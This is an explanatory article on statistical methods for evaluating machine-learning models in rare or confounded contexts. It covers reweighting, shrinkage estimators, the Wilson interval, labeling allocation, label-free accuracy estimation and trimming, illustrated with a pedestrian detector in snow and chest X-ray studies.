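This can change the conclusion. Suppose the 100 daytime snow images come from ten drives, with ten images each, and the results within a drive have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the daytime rate is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be for independent images. The standard error of the standardised rate in snow rises from 2.2 to 4.1 points, even if all the night images are independent. The 95% interval for the gap between clear weather and snow then runs from about −2 to 15 points, so the company could no longer conclude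 that snow makes a difference. With only ten drives, even this interval is probably a little too narrow.

### AUROC and average precision

A detection rate is an average over images, so weighting it is simple. AUROC, the AUC from the hip-fracture study, is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative image. Each pair therefore gets the product of its two images' weights:

$$\text{AUROC}_w=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}w_i w_j\,\mathbf{1}[f_i>f_j]}{\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}w_i\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}w_j}.$$

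Here $f_i$ is the model's score, and $\mathbf{1}[f_i>f_j]$ is 1 when the positive image scores higher and 0 otherwise.

Averaging the AUROCs of the strata would give a different number, because many pairs contain images from two strata. For example, a detector might perfectly separate roads with and without pedestrians by day, and also at night, but give every night image a lower score than every daytime one. Its AUROC is then 1 in both strata. When the company pools them, the detector misranks every pair that has a pedestrian at night and an empty road by day. If 71% of the positive images and 71% of the negative images are from the day, those pairs make up 0.29 × 0.71 = 21% of the total, and the pooled AUROC is 0.79. With the snow images' mix of 10% day and 90% night, it would be 0.91.

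Average precision also depends on how common the positives are, as in the skateboard example. The weighted version replaces the counts of correct detections and false alarms at every threshold with sums of their weights. Suppose that at one threshold the detector raises 10 false alarms alongside its 90 correct detections in the daytime snow images, and 200 alongside its 630 in the nighttime ones. The unweighted precision is 720/930 = 77%. With weights, the correct detections add up to 842 and the false alarms to 135, so the precision is 842/977 = 86%.

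False alarms also complicate the choice of strata. The image gives a false alarm's time of day, but there is no real pedestrian whose size or occlusion can be recorded. The company can use the size of the detector's box instead, but there is no obvious substitute for occlusion.

*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives weighted, outcome-model and doubly robust estimators for the AUC in a target population. It uses the same approach to choose the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of positive cases that a model detects) and specificity (the share of negative cases that it correctly reports as negative) in that population. This threshold may differ from the best one for the test set. Estimates at high thresholds need particular caution because the effective sample size is much smaller there, as *Doubly Robust Augmented Model Accuracy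 Transfer Inference with High Dimensional Features* (2022) points out.

### Making label and context independent

The weights so far hold darkness or other confounders fixed. A different set of weights estimates performance in a population where the context gives no clue to the label. In the test data, the joint distribution of image $x$, label $y$ and context $c$ is $P(x\mid y,c)\,P(y\mid c)\,P(c)$. In the wanted population it is $P(x\mid y,c)\,P(y)\,P(c)$. Dividing the second by the first gives

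$$w(y,c)=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid c)}.$$

In the enlarged test set with 10,000 empty roads, half of all the images show a pedestrian, but only 1,000 of the 5,000 snow images do. A snow image with a pedestrian therefore has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and one without has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The detector was right on 720 of the snow images with a pedestrian and 3,800 of those without, so its weighted accuracy in snow is (720 × 2.5 + 3,800 × 0.625)/5,000 = 83.5%, which matches the earlier figure.

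The derivation assumes that images with a given label and context look the same in both populations.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025) obtained such weights by permutation weighting in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. They shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data to break any link between label and context, then trained a classifier to distinguish shuffled cases from real ones. If the classifier gives an image probability $\eta$ of being a shuffled case, the image's weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. In the example, shuffling would increase the number of snow images with a pedestrian label from 1,000 to about 2,500, so their weight is again 2.5. The method can handle many contexts at once, including ones measured on a continuous scale. They used it to retrain models and noted that a few images get very large weights when the groups are very unequal.

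Such weights are especially likely in medicine. If 10% of patients have a disease, a sick patient whose history implied a 10% chance of it has a weight of 1. If the history implied a 0.1% chance, the weight is 0.1/0.001 = 100. A healthy patient whose history implied a 99.9% chance of disease has a weight of 0.9/0.001 = 900. Clipping the probabilities at 0.001 and 0.999 makes these the largest possible weights for sick and healthy patients, but a single X-ray can still count as much as 100 ordinary ones. Small errors in small probabilities also change the weights a lot. If the sick patient's chance was really 1% instead of 0.1%, the weight should be 10 instead of 100.

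### Chest X-rays and the patient's history

In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst applied these weights to MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. A doctor who orders an X-ray usually knows the patient's history. A model that succeeds partly by recognising signs of that history in the image adds less to what the doctor already knows than its overall score suggests.

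The researchers split the patients into training, validation and test groups, with 167,291, 21,239 and 20,770 images respectively. For each X-ray, they collected the discharge summaries from the patient's earlier hospital stays and ignored anything written during the current one. They used language models to convert the notes into numbers, then trained classifiers to predict 13 labels from those numbers without the image. They used the resulting pre-test probability as the context.

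The notes predicted every label better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.566 to 0.765. Some of the clues made medical sense, such as "rib" and "clavicle", which were among the most useful words for predicting fractures in a simpler version based on word counts.

The researchers then tested a DenseNet121 X-ray model in three ways: on the ordinary test set, with the weights above, and on matched pairs. They paired every positive image with a negative one that had nearly the same pre-test probability.

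| Label | Notes alone | X-ray model, ordinary | Weighted | Matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lung lesion | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.720 | 0.598 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.751 | 0.891 | 0.861 | 0.749 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.745 | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| Pneumothorax (air around a lung) | 0.712 | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.722 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.701 | 0.811 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
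| Support devices | 0.682 | 0.906 | 0.885 | 0.833 |
| Fracture | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.655 | 0.606 |
| Other pleural disease | 0.654 | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.618 |
| Consolidation | 0.633 | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.641 |
| Lung opacity | 0.628 | 0.749 | 0.721 | 0.665 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.623 | 0.801 | 0.775 | 0.695 |
| Pneumonia | 0.592 | 0.707 | 0.692 | 0.624 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.566 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.589 |

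Weighting lowered the X-ray model's AUROC on all 13 labels, but the drop was significant on only six. Matching lowered it significantly on all 13, usually by much more.

A small fall under weighting isn't good evidence that a model ignores the patient's history. When the notes barely predict a label, every weight is close to 1 and the weighted test is almost the same as the ordinary one. That probably explains why the fall for enlarged cardiomediastinum was only 0.003. Wang and colleagues also suspect that calibration matters, because the significant falls were for labels with comparatively well-calibrated predictions. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

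The weights could still be extreme. One patient in the test data had a pre-test probability of pleural effusion of 0.0003. The patient's X-ray showed no effusion, so its weight was below 1. About 23% of the X-rays in the full dataset show an effusion, so if this X-ray had shown one, its weight would have been about 770 without clipping and 230 with it.

#### Why weighting and matching differ

Weighting and matching both remove the link between history and label, but they produce different populations. Weighting gives sick and healthy patients the same mix of histories as the full patient group. Matching keeps the sick patients as they are and chooses healthy ones with similar histories. The matched population therefore contains many more patients whose histories made illness seem likely.

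In an invented example, 800 patients have a low pre-test probability of illness and 200 have a high one. Of the low-risk patients, 5% are ill, compared with 30% of the high-risk patients. The model correctly clears 95% of the healthy low-risk patients and 80% of the healthy high-risk patients.

| | High-risk share of the ill | High-risk share of the healthy | Healthy patients correctly cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
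| Original | 60% | 16% | 92.7% |
| Weighted | 20% | 20% | 92.0% |
| Matched | 60% | 60% | 86.0% |

The model and its performance within each risk group are the same in every row, so the larger fall under matching comes entirely from a larger share of healthy patients who are difficult to classify. Matching can be the better test for a hospital that mostly X-rays people it already suspects of being ill. The weighted figure is more relevant for a model meant to screen everyone.

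#### Shortcut or harder images

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the falls. The model may rely on visual signs that go along with the patient's history but aren't signs of the disease. Or healthy patients with a high pre-test probability may have X-rays that are harder to read, for example because they show other abnormalities. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation quite firmly in the abstract, but they concede in the discussion that their tests can't distinguish between the two.

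There is some evidence that the images are harder. The researchers also divided the test set by pre-test probability, and the AUROC was lower in the top quarter than in the bottom quarter for 12 of the 13 labels. The difference was significant for seven. For edema, the AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.812. Patients within a quarter have more similar histories than patients in general, so the model has less of a shortcut there.

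But pneumothorax fits this explanation less well. Its AUROC was 0.862 in the bottom quarter, 0.880 in the middle half and 0.842 in the top quarter, all far above the 0.722 in the matched set. Either the model benefits from differences in history within these groups, or the healthy patients who most resemble the sick ones are much harder to classify than the rest of their group.

The model's scores also rose with the pre-test probability, in healthy patients as well as sick ones. With a single threshold set to clear 95% of all healthy patients, the model detected 25% of edema cases in the bottom quarter and 52% in the top quarter. It cleared 99% of healthy patients in the bottom quarter but only 87% in the top. With a separate threshold for each quarter, it instead detected 60% of cases in the bottom quarter and 30% in the top. A hospital that used a single threshold would therefore miss most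 of the unexpected cases of edema, even though the model is better at distinguishing sick from healthy patients in the bottom quarter than in the top.

The confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the bootstrap drew individual images within each label rather than whole patients. The study also covers only people with an earlier hospital stay and only two older network designs. The researchers tried BiomedCLIP, a medical image-and-text model, without further training, but its average AUROC of 0.585 was too low for a useful comparison. To separate the two explanations, one could ask radiologists to read the matched images without the patients' histories. If their performance fell as much as the model's, the images themselves would be harder.

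## Contexts with only a few test images

Weighting changes how much each test image counts, but it can't add information to a cell that has few images. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all 30 images of a rare context. If its true failure rate is $p$, it gets through $n$ independent images without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

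$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 30 images, this is 9.5%, so a perfect score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detector that misses almost one person in ten. Solving for $n$ gives the number of images needed to show that the failure rate is below $p$:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Showing that a detector's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 images with no failures, or 473 with one failure. The images must be independent, so 299 frames from five drives would be much weaker evidence.

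When a cell has both successes and failures, people often report the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works badly for small counts. For 30 successes out of 30, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use for accuracy in small groups, avoids this. With an observed rate $\hat a$ and $z=1.96$, it is

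$$\frac{\hat a+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Pedestrians found | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 of 30 | 100–100% | 88.6–100% |
| 6 of 10 | 29.6–90.4% | 31.3–83.2% |
| 90 of 100 (snow by day) | 84.1–95.9% | 82.6–94.5% |

The lower end for 30 of 30 is 88.6%, not 90.5%, because the Wilson interval is two-sided and also approximate.

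### Borrowing from other cells

Suppose the company also has ten images taken in sleet by day, and the detector finds six of the ten pedestrians. The interval from 31% to 83% is too wide to be very useful. But the company has also tested the detector in rain, fog and snow, where its detection rates average 85%, and it seems the estimate for sleet should take those results into account.

One way to use it is to treat the other results as a prior, as if the company had already seen $m$ sleet images with a detection rate of $a_0$. With $x$ successes in $n$ real images, the estimate is

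$$\frac{x+m\,a_0}{n+m}.$$

If the model succeeds on 6 of 10 images and the prior is worth 20 images at 85%, the estimate is (6 + 17)/30 = 76.7%. The real images get a third of the weight. With 60 successes in 100 images, they would get five sixths of the weight, and the estimate would be 64.2%. Statisticians call this pull towards a common value "shrinkage".

Shrinkage helps if sleet is much like the other kinds of weather. With ten images and a true rate of 80% in sleet, shrinkage reduces the typical error of the estimate from 12.6 points to 5.4. But if the true rate is 50%, shrinkage increases the typical error from 15.8 points to 23.9. In this example, shrinkage makes the estimate more accurate, on average, for any true rate between about 64% and 95%.

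Shrinkage is a serious problem for anyone looking for failures, because it distorts the estimates most for contexts that really differ from the rest. Suppose the company requires a detection rate of at least 70%. A detector with a true rate of 50% in sleet would pass 17% of the time on its raw result, but 83% of the time if the estimate also used the prior.

Choosing a prior means assuming something about how much contexts differ. If the company uses a prior worth 20 images at 85%, it assumes that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points around 85%. A true rate of 50% would then be more than four standard deviations away, so the company has almost ruled it out before looking at any images.

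Empirical Bayes methods estimate this spread from the data instead. If $Z$ is the cell's own rate, $\sigma^2$ its sampling variance, $f$ the value predicted from other cells and $A$ the variance of the true rates around such predictions, the estimate is

$$\frac{A}{A+\sigma^2}\,Z+\frac{\sigma^2}{A+\sigma^2}\,f.$$

If the cells vary far more than chance would explain, $A$ is large and each cell's estimate stays close to its own result. But $A$ is an average over all the cells. If a model performs similarly in 19 contexts and terribly in one, $A$ can still be small, and the estimate for that one context is pulled toward the others.

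### Three methods

The prediction $f$ can be more specific than an overall average. Sleet at night probably resembles sleet by day in some ways and snow at night in others. Three methods use such relations between cells. They were developed for subgroups of people defined by combinations such as race, sex and age, which raise the same statistical problem as combinations of weather and light.

#### Model-based metrics

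Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, model the scores that a classifier gives, rather than its success rate. Their method needs the score and the right answer for every case, the subgroup, and any other conditions that might matter. It has five steps:

1. Choose a model of how the scores are distributed given the right answer, the subgroup and the other conditions. For example, the scores might follow a normal distribution whose mean is the sum of an effect of weather and an effect of light.
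2. Fit it to all the cases together, using Bayesian methods.
3. Check how well it predicts scores that were left out of the fit. The comparison is a smoothed histogram of each subgroup's own scores. If the histogram does better, change the model or go back to the subgroup's raw result.
4. Simulate many scores from the fitted model and calculate the performance figure from them.
5. Repeat on resampled data to get an interval.

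The snow example shows what this can achieve. Suppose the detector reports every pedestrian whose score is above zero, and that the scores in each cell are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The detection rates for clear days, clear nights and snowy nights are 95%, 80% and 70%, which correspond to mean scores of 1.64, 0.84 and 0.52. If snow lowers the mean by as much during the day as it does at night, the mean for snow by day is 1.33, which gives a detection rate of 90.8%. That is very close to the observed 90%, and it didn't take a single daytime snow image. (Pedestrians for whom the detector produces no box at all have no score, so in practice someone would have to decide how to treat them.)

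Miller and colleagues tested the method on simulated heart-disease predictions for five million people, for which they could calculate the true figures. They drew samples of 10,000 in six scenarios, and in each scenario at least one of their three score models gave more accurate estimates than the raw subgroup results. The gains were largest in the smallest subgroups. But when conditions interacted, for example when the effect of race depended on age, a model that only added up the effects had much larger errors in the AUC than the raw results did. The check in step 3 detected this problem, but it would have little power to show that a model is wrong in a cell with only ten images.

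#### Structured regression

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) model the performance figure directly in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Their method therefore also works for systems that don't produce scores, such as speech recognition.

The first step is to calculate the raw rate $Z_a$ in each cell $a$ and estimate its variance as $\sigma^2/n_a$, with one $\sigma^2$ for all cells. The second is to describe each cell by a list of features $\phi_a$. For the detector, these would include its weather, its time of day, and an indicator that is 1 for that cell alone. One can add averages of other conditions, such as the mean height of the pedestrians. The third step is to find the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

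$$\sum_a\frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}\bigl(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_a-Z_a\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|.$$

The first part rewards fitting the observed rates, especially in large cells. The second is the lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The method returns the raw rates if $\lambda$ is zero and gives every cell the same rate if $\lambda$ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking predictions on the rest.

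Because every cell has its own indicator, the model can in principle represent any set of rates. However, with the other coefficients held fixed, the coefficient on a cell's indicator stays at zero until the cell's raw rate differs from the prediction by more than $\lambda\sigma^2/2n_a$. The raw rate of a cell with ten images must therefore differ from the prediction by ten times as much as that of a cell with 100 before the method treats the cell as different.

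The estimate also depends on whether effects add up in scores or in detection rates. If they add up in detection rates, the rate for snow by day should be 95% − 10% = 85%, not 90.8%. This choice can shift the estimate by several points for a cell with ten images, but it would matter little for a cell with thousands, because the cell's own results would mostly determine the estimate.

Herlihy and colleagues also test whether the combined effects are enough to explain the results. In the snow example, the effect of snow is 5 points larger at night than by day, but this difference has a standard error of 3.5, so the company can't tell whether snow does more harm in the dark. In their speech data, a similar interaction between race and gender seemed very clear when they treated 4,282 recordings as independent, but they could no longer detect it when they averaged the results for each of the 105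 speakers.

#### SureMap

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) requires only each cell's rate, its number of cases and one estimate of the variance of individual results. It treats a cell's true rate as the sum of several random effects. For the detector, these would be one effect shared by all cells, one for the weather, one for the time of day and one specific to the cell. Each kind of effect has its own variance $\tau^2$.

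These variances determine how much any two cells have in common. Snow by day and snow at night share the overall effect and the weather effect, for instance, but not the others. If the matrix $\Lambda$ contains these shared amounts for every pair of cells, and $\Sigma$ has the sampling variances $\sigma^2/n_a$ on its diagonal, the estimates are

$$\hat\mu=\Lambda(\Lambda+\Sigma)^{-1}Z.$$

This extends the empirical Bayes formula to many related cells. The estimate for a cell with few images draws most heavily on the cells it has most in common with.

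The method then chooses the variances using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the average error of $\hat\mu$ without requiring the true rates. The formula adds up how far the estimates move from the raw rates and how strongly each estimate still depends on its own raw rate. This avoids splitting up data that are already scarce. The formula assumes the raw rates have roughly normal errors, which is doubtful for a cell with ten images and one or two failures.

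SureMap and structured regression also make the rough assumption that all individual results have the same variance. In the snow example, the pooled variance is 0.085. If the true rate in sleet is 60%, individual results there have a variance of 0.24, so both methods would treat the ten sleet results as nearly three times as precise as they are. This reduces the shrinkage for a cell where the model does badly, but an interval based on the same variance would be too narrow.

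SureMap can also use data from other users of the same model, who could share their detection rates and counts without sharing any images. Khodak and colleagues tested this kind of sharing on census records from 50 US states and territories. When they used a tenth of the data, sharing halved the error for a typical state and increased it for only two.

The SureMap paper warns that shrinkage biases the results towards smaller disparities between groups, and advises looking at intervals as well as estimates. SureMap doesn't supply intervals, but the paper suggests obtaining them with techniques for regression.

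### How the methods compare

| | Model-based metrics | Structured regression | SureMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it models | Individual scores | Cell rates | Cell rates |
| Main assumption | The form of the score distribution | A few terms explain most differences | Effects and errors are roughly normal |
| How it sets the borrowing | Bayesian fit | Cross-validation | Estimated error formula |
| Test data | Simulated patients, hospital records | Hospital records, speech | Hospital and census records, speech |

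All three papers use the same collection of US hospital records of people with diabetes, though their models predict different outcomes. Herlihy and colleagues used 73,988 admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. They divided patients into 32 subgroups, a quarter of which had fewer than ten patients in the sample. In subgroups of at most 25 patients, structured regression was much more accurate than both the raw results and model-based metrics. Its intervals contained the truth about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones. The intervals from model-based metrics missed the truth too often.

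But two much simpler methods did about as well as structured regression. One was empirical Bayes with an overall average as the prediction. The other was the James–Stein estimator, which moves every cell's estimate the same fraction of the way toward the average.

Khodak and colleagues found SureMap significantly more accurate than structured regression and a version of James–Stein on the diabetes records and on a set of census records. On speech data, it was about as accurate as James–Stein. They didn't test model-based metrics, so the evidence that SureMap would beat them comes from combining two different experiments. In the smallest speech samples, using the overall rate for every group gave the best estimates on average, although it did poorly on the small groups.

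#### Tests on images

None of these tests used images, but Fogliato and colleagues tested an empirical Bayes estimator on images, using a flexible regression to predict each subgroup's accuracy. They had CLIP classify images from about 30 datasets, grouped similar images automatically and sampled 20 images from each group.

The regression alone was better than the raw results on some datasets but failed badly on others, such as handwritten digits, where accuracy varied widely between groups. Empirical Bayes avoided this failure because it accounted for the variation and kept its estimates close to the raw results, so it improved on them only slightly. On image captioning, where the groups were more alike, its mean squared error was 80% lower than that of the raw results.

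The typical gain is smaller. In the paper's main tests, on language models answering questions, borrowing lowered the mean squared error by a median of 19% with ten questions per group. Matching that without borrowing would take about 12 questions per group. Borrowing takes little effort, but labeling two more images per context would often help as much.

Fogliato and colleagues point out that their 95% intervals cover the truth in 95% of subgroups on average, not in each subgroup. This weakness matters especially here. An evaluator with 20 contexts could have intervals that always contain the truth for 19 of them and never for the twentieth. The method also did worse with fewer than ten subgroups, probably because it had too few to learn from. The company in the snow example has only four cells, so it would learn very little about how much cells usually vary.

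When evaluators have reason to worry about a rare context, they should therefore report the raw result and its Wilson interval first. A shrunken estimate is a useful addition, particularly for ranking many contexts, but they shouldn't rely on it to judge whether a context is safe.

### Spending a labeling budget

A company often has more unlabeled images than it can afford to label. Suppose its cars have collected 20,000 snow images, 2,000 by day and 18,000 at night, and it can label 1,000. A random sample would contain about 100 daytime images, as in the original test set. Each file's time stamp already shows whether the image was taken by day or at night, so the company can choose how many of each to label.

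For a fixed total number of labels, the standard error of the standardised rate is smallest when the number of labels in each stratum, $n_s$, depends on its share of the target mix, $q_s$, and its detection rate, $a_s$, as follows:

$$n_s\propto q_s\sqrt{a_s(1-a_s)}.$$

For snow, this gives 0.71 × 0.30 = 0.213 by day and 0.29 × 0.458 = 0.133 at night, so about 62% of the labels should go to daytime images. Other aims lead to different allocations:

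| What the company wants to know | Daytime labels | Night labels | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection rate in snow as filmed | 68 | 932 | 1.4 points |
| Standardised rate, 71% day | 616 | 384 | 1.1 points |
| Rate for the delivery company, 90% day | 855 | 145 | 1.0 points |
| Each cell's rate, equally precisely | 300 | 700 | 1.7 points each |

With the original 100 daytime and 900 night images, the standardised rate has a standard error of 2.2 points. The company would need about 4,000 labels in those proportions to match the precision of 1,000 well-chosen ones. The exact allocation matters much less. Labeling 710 daytime and 290 night images, in proportion to the target mix, also gives a standard error of 1.1 points. This helps because the formula requires detection rates that the company doesn't know yet. A small pilot can supply rough estimates, but a cell with no failures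 in the pilot needs a cautious guess at its failure rate, because the formula would otherwise give it no labels.

The labeled sample no longer has the same mix as the snow images. With 616 daytime and 384 night images, its raw detection rate is 82.3%, which is not the rate for either the snow images or the target population. To undo the uneven sampling, the company divides each result by its probability of labeling that image. Each daytime image then counts for 2,000/616 = 3.25 images and each night image for 18,000/384 = 46.9. The rate returns to 72%. Also multiplying by the weights for the target mix gives 84.2%.

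This requires selecting images at random within each cell and giving every image a non-zero chance of selection. For example, if a tagger picks out likely sleet images, the company could label all of those and a random 5% of the rest. Each sleet image found among the rest would count 20 times. If the company labeled only the tagged images, no weight could make up for the sleet images the tagger missed.

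More labels don't help if the selection of images is biased. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the choice between versions of a model. Suppose detector A is really 2 points better than detector B, but the selection of images makes B look 1 point better. If the difference between their results on a single image has a standard deviation of 0.3, the paper's formula gives a 37% chance of choosing A with 100 labels and a 5% chance with 2,500.

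This kind of decision doesn't require labels for images on which all the candidates agree, because those images can't affect the choice. On a set of artificially degraded photographs, the same study's method chose equally accurate versions with about 612 labels instead of 7,065. Without weights, those labels would give a poor estimate of accuracy, since they come mainly from images on which the candidates disagree.

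### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabeled images alone can also provide some information. A classifier usually gives a confidence with each answer. If these confidences are well calibrated, their average over unlabeled images of a context estimates the classifier's accuracy there. A detector is harder to assess this way because it gives a confidence for each box it reports, but none for the people it misses.

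Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, use an intermediate stage of the detector's calculation. Many detectors first propose a lot of overlapping boxes, then keep the most confident one in each place and discard the others. Yoo and colleagues calculate two scores from the boxes before and after this step:

- Consistency looks at final boxes with low confidence. It is high when such a box closely matches a larger box drawn around all the proposals that overlap it. The detector then keeps returning to a place without being sure that anything is there, which tends to accompany poor performance.
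- Reliability looks at final boxes with high confidence. It is high when the proposals around them also have high confidence, which tends to accompany good performance.

To turn the scores into an estimate, they took labeled datasets and made 50 altered versions of each, using ten kinds of damage, such as artificial snow, frost and fog, at five levels of severity. They then fitted a linear equation that predicts mean average precision from the two scores, and applied it to a dataset they had left out of the fit. They repeated the experiment with different alterations, such as changes in brightness and rotation.

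The table gives the typical error in points of mean average precision, averaged over four detectors and both sets of alterations:

| Method | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average confidence | 6.03 | 9.27 |
| Share of boxes above a confidence threshold | 6.62 | 9.17 |
| Stability of boxes under small random changes to the network | 6.22 | 6.94 |
| Consistency and reliability | 3.57 | 4.61 |

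The new method was the most accurate in all eight pedestrian settings and in seven of the eight vehicle settings. Still, an error of 3.57 points is large compared with the 6.45-point effect of snow in the example, although the two use different measures. The errors grew as the damage became more severe.

Yoo and colleagues used the altered images to fit the equation, then tested it on the left-out datasets in their original form. Their main results therefore show that the equation carries over to new collections of road and street images, but they don't show how well it carries over from artificial snow to real snow.

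#### When the detector is confidently wrong

Every method of this kind assumes that the link between the detector's outputs and its errors is the same in the new context. Suppose the detector mistakes snow-covered signposts for people and gives high confidence to all its proposals around each post. Reliability goes up, so the method predicts better performance even though the detector is raising false alarms. If heavy snow hides someone so well that the detector proposes no box there, the missed person doesn't affect either score.

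Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, identify overconfidence as a main obstacle and find that class imbalance often makes it worse. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects the confidence separately for each class, because a single correction would mostly reflect the common classes. This should help if the model is overconfident about a rare type of object, but less if it is overconfident about ordinary pedestrians in sleet, since a correction learned from all pedestrians would mostly reflect clear weather.

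Another approach compares the mix of labels a model predicts with the mix in its training data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested this on radar signals instead of images. As the mix of predicted labels shifted, the estimates stayed more accurate than those based on average confidence, and most were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. But a rare context can change the real mix of labels. If there are fewer pedestrians on snowy roads, a detector that correctly reports fewer would seem to be missing some.

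#### Combining predictions with a few labels

A small labeled sample can correct such errors. Suppose the company has 1,000 daytime snow images and labels a random 100 of them. It uses the detector's outputs to predict the detector's success on every image, and these predictions average 94%. On the 100 labeled images, the predictions average 95%, but the detector finds 90% of the pedestrians. The predictions are therefore 5 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 94% − 5% = 89%. This calculation has the same form as the doubly robust estimator.

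If the predictions explain 36% of the variation in the results, the standard error falls from 3 points to about 2.5. Even very overconfident predictions don't bias the estimate, as long as the company chose the labeled images at random or knows their sampling probabilities. But with ten labels and a true rate of 60%, the standard error would still be about 12 points.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) adds shrinkage to this approach. It first corrects the predictions for each group with that group's labels, then pulls the corrected estimates towards a model shared by all groups. It also proposes a score for choosing how much to shrink, corrected because checking the choice on the labels used for fitting would be misleading. In the paper's tests, the corrected score led to the same choices as a separate validation sample and estimated the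 remaining error much more accurately. Because the score measures error across groups, it can lead to a degree of shrinkage that is good for most contexts but bad for the one that differs.

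## Contexts with no comparable test images

Suppose all 900 of the company's snow images were taken at night, while the target mix is still 71% day and 29% night. The weight for daytime snow images would be 0.71 divided by zero, which is undefined.

Changing the weights of the night images doesn't help, because the calculation still assumes a detection rate for daytime snow that nobody measured. If each night image has a weight of 0.29, the weighted detections divided by 900 come to 20.3%, which would be right if the detector missed everyone in daytime snow. Normalising the weights gives 70%, which would be right if daytime snow were as hard as snow at night.

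No method that uses only the company's test results can avoid this. If two detectors have the same results in the three cells with images, but one finds every pedestrian in daytime snow, which has no images, and the other finds none, their standardised rates in snow are 91.3% and 20.3%. Any such method gives both detectors the same estimate, which must be at least 35 points wrong for one of them.

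This also applies to doubly robust estimators, as *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) explains for off-policy evaluation. That field uses records collected under one rule for choosing actions to estimate how well another would work. For example, it might use clicks collected under an old rule for recommending articles to estimate how a new rule would do. If the old rule never took an action in some situation, the records contain no results to correct the outcome model with, so the error of the doubly robust estimate depends on the model's error there. If the company's outcome model is 5 points too high for daytime snow, the standardised rate is 0.71 × 5 = 3.6 points too high.

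If the company can't film or make the missing images, it can narrow the question, report a range, or make an assumption about how the model performs in the context with no images.

### Narrowing the question

The simplest way to narrow the question is to consider only night. At night the detector finds 80% of pedestrians in clear weather and 70% in snow, a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 1.8. This is a good answer for night, but night makes up only 29% of the target mix. The daytime gap in the original data was 5 points, so a reader who applied the night figure to the day would have overestimated the daytime effect of snow by a factor of two.

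#### Trimming

Dropping strata in this way is called trimming. Researchers also trim strata that have only a little data. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) worked out when trimming makes an estimate more precise, starting with an example that has two strata.

Let $e_s$ be the share of stratum $s$'s images that show snow, $q_s$ the stratum's share of all $N$ images, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single result, assumed equal everywhere. The variance of the gap over both strata is

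$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_s\frac{q_s}{e_s(1-e_s)},$$

while the variance of the gap at night alone is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{q_{\text{night}}\,e_{\text{night}}(1-e_{\text{night}})}.$$

With the original four cells, the factors multiplying $\sigma^2/N$ are 52.5 and 16.1. By this criterion, the company should drop the daytime images, even though 100 of them show snow. The actual improvement is smaller, with the standard error falling from 2.2 points to 1.8, because the detector's daytime results vary less than assumed in the formula.

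With many conditions, the same reasoning leads to dropping all images whose probability of the context is too close to 0 or 1. The published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009), gives the still common rule of thumb of discarding everything with a probability outside 0.1 to 0.9. Snow makes up 1.4% of the daytime images and 31% of the night images, so this rule also keeps only the night images.

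Trimming can remove most of a dataset. In well-known data on a job-training program, the optimal selection in the 2006 paper dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people, because most of the comparison group was nothing like the trainees. The paper acknowledges that the remaining people are not the group anyone set out to study, and that they were selected because it is hard to draw conclusions about the rest.

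The rule of thumb works poorly for rare contexts. If a context appears in 1% of the images, the strata where its share reaches 10% can hold at most 10% of all images, so the rule discards at least 90%. Whether the rule keeps a stratum also depends on how many images of the common context the company has. If the company deleted 8,000 of its 9,000 clear images at random, snow would make up about 11% of the remaining daytime images and 80% of the night ones. The rule would then keep both strata, even though the company would know less than before.

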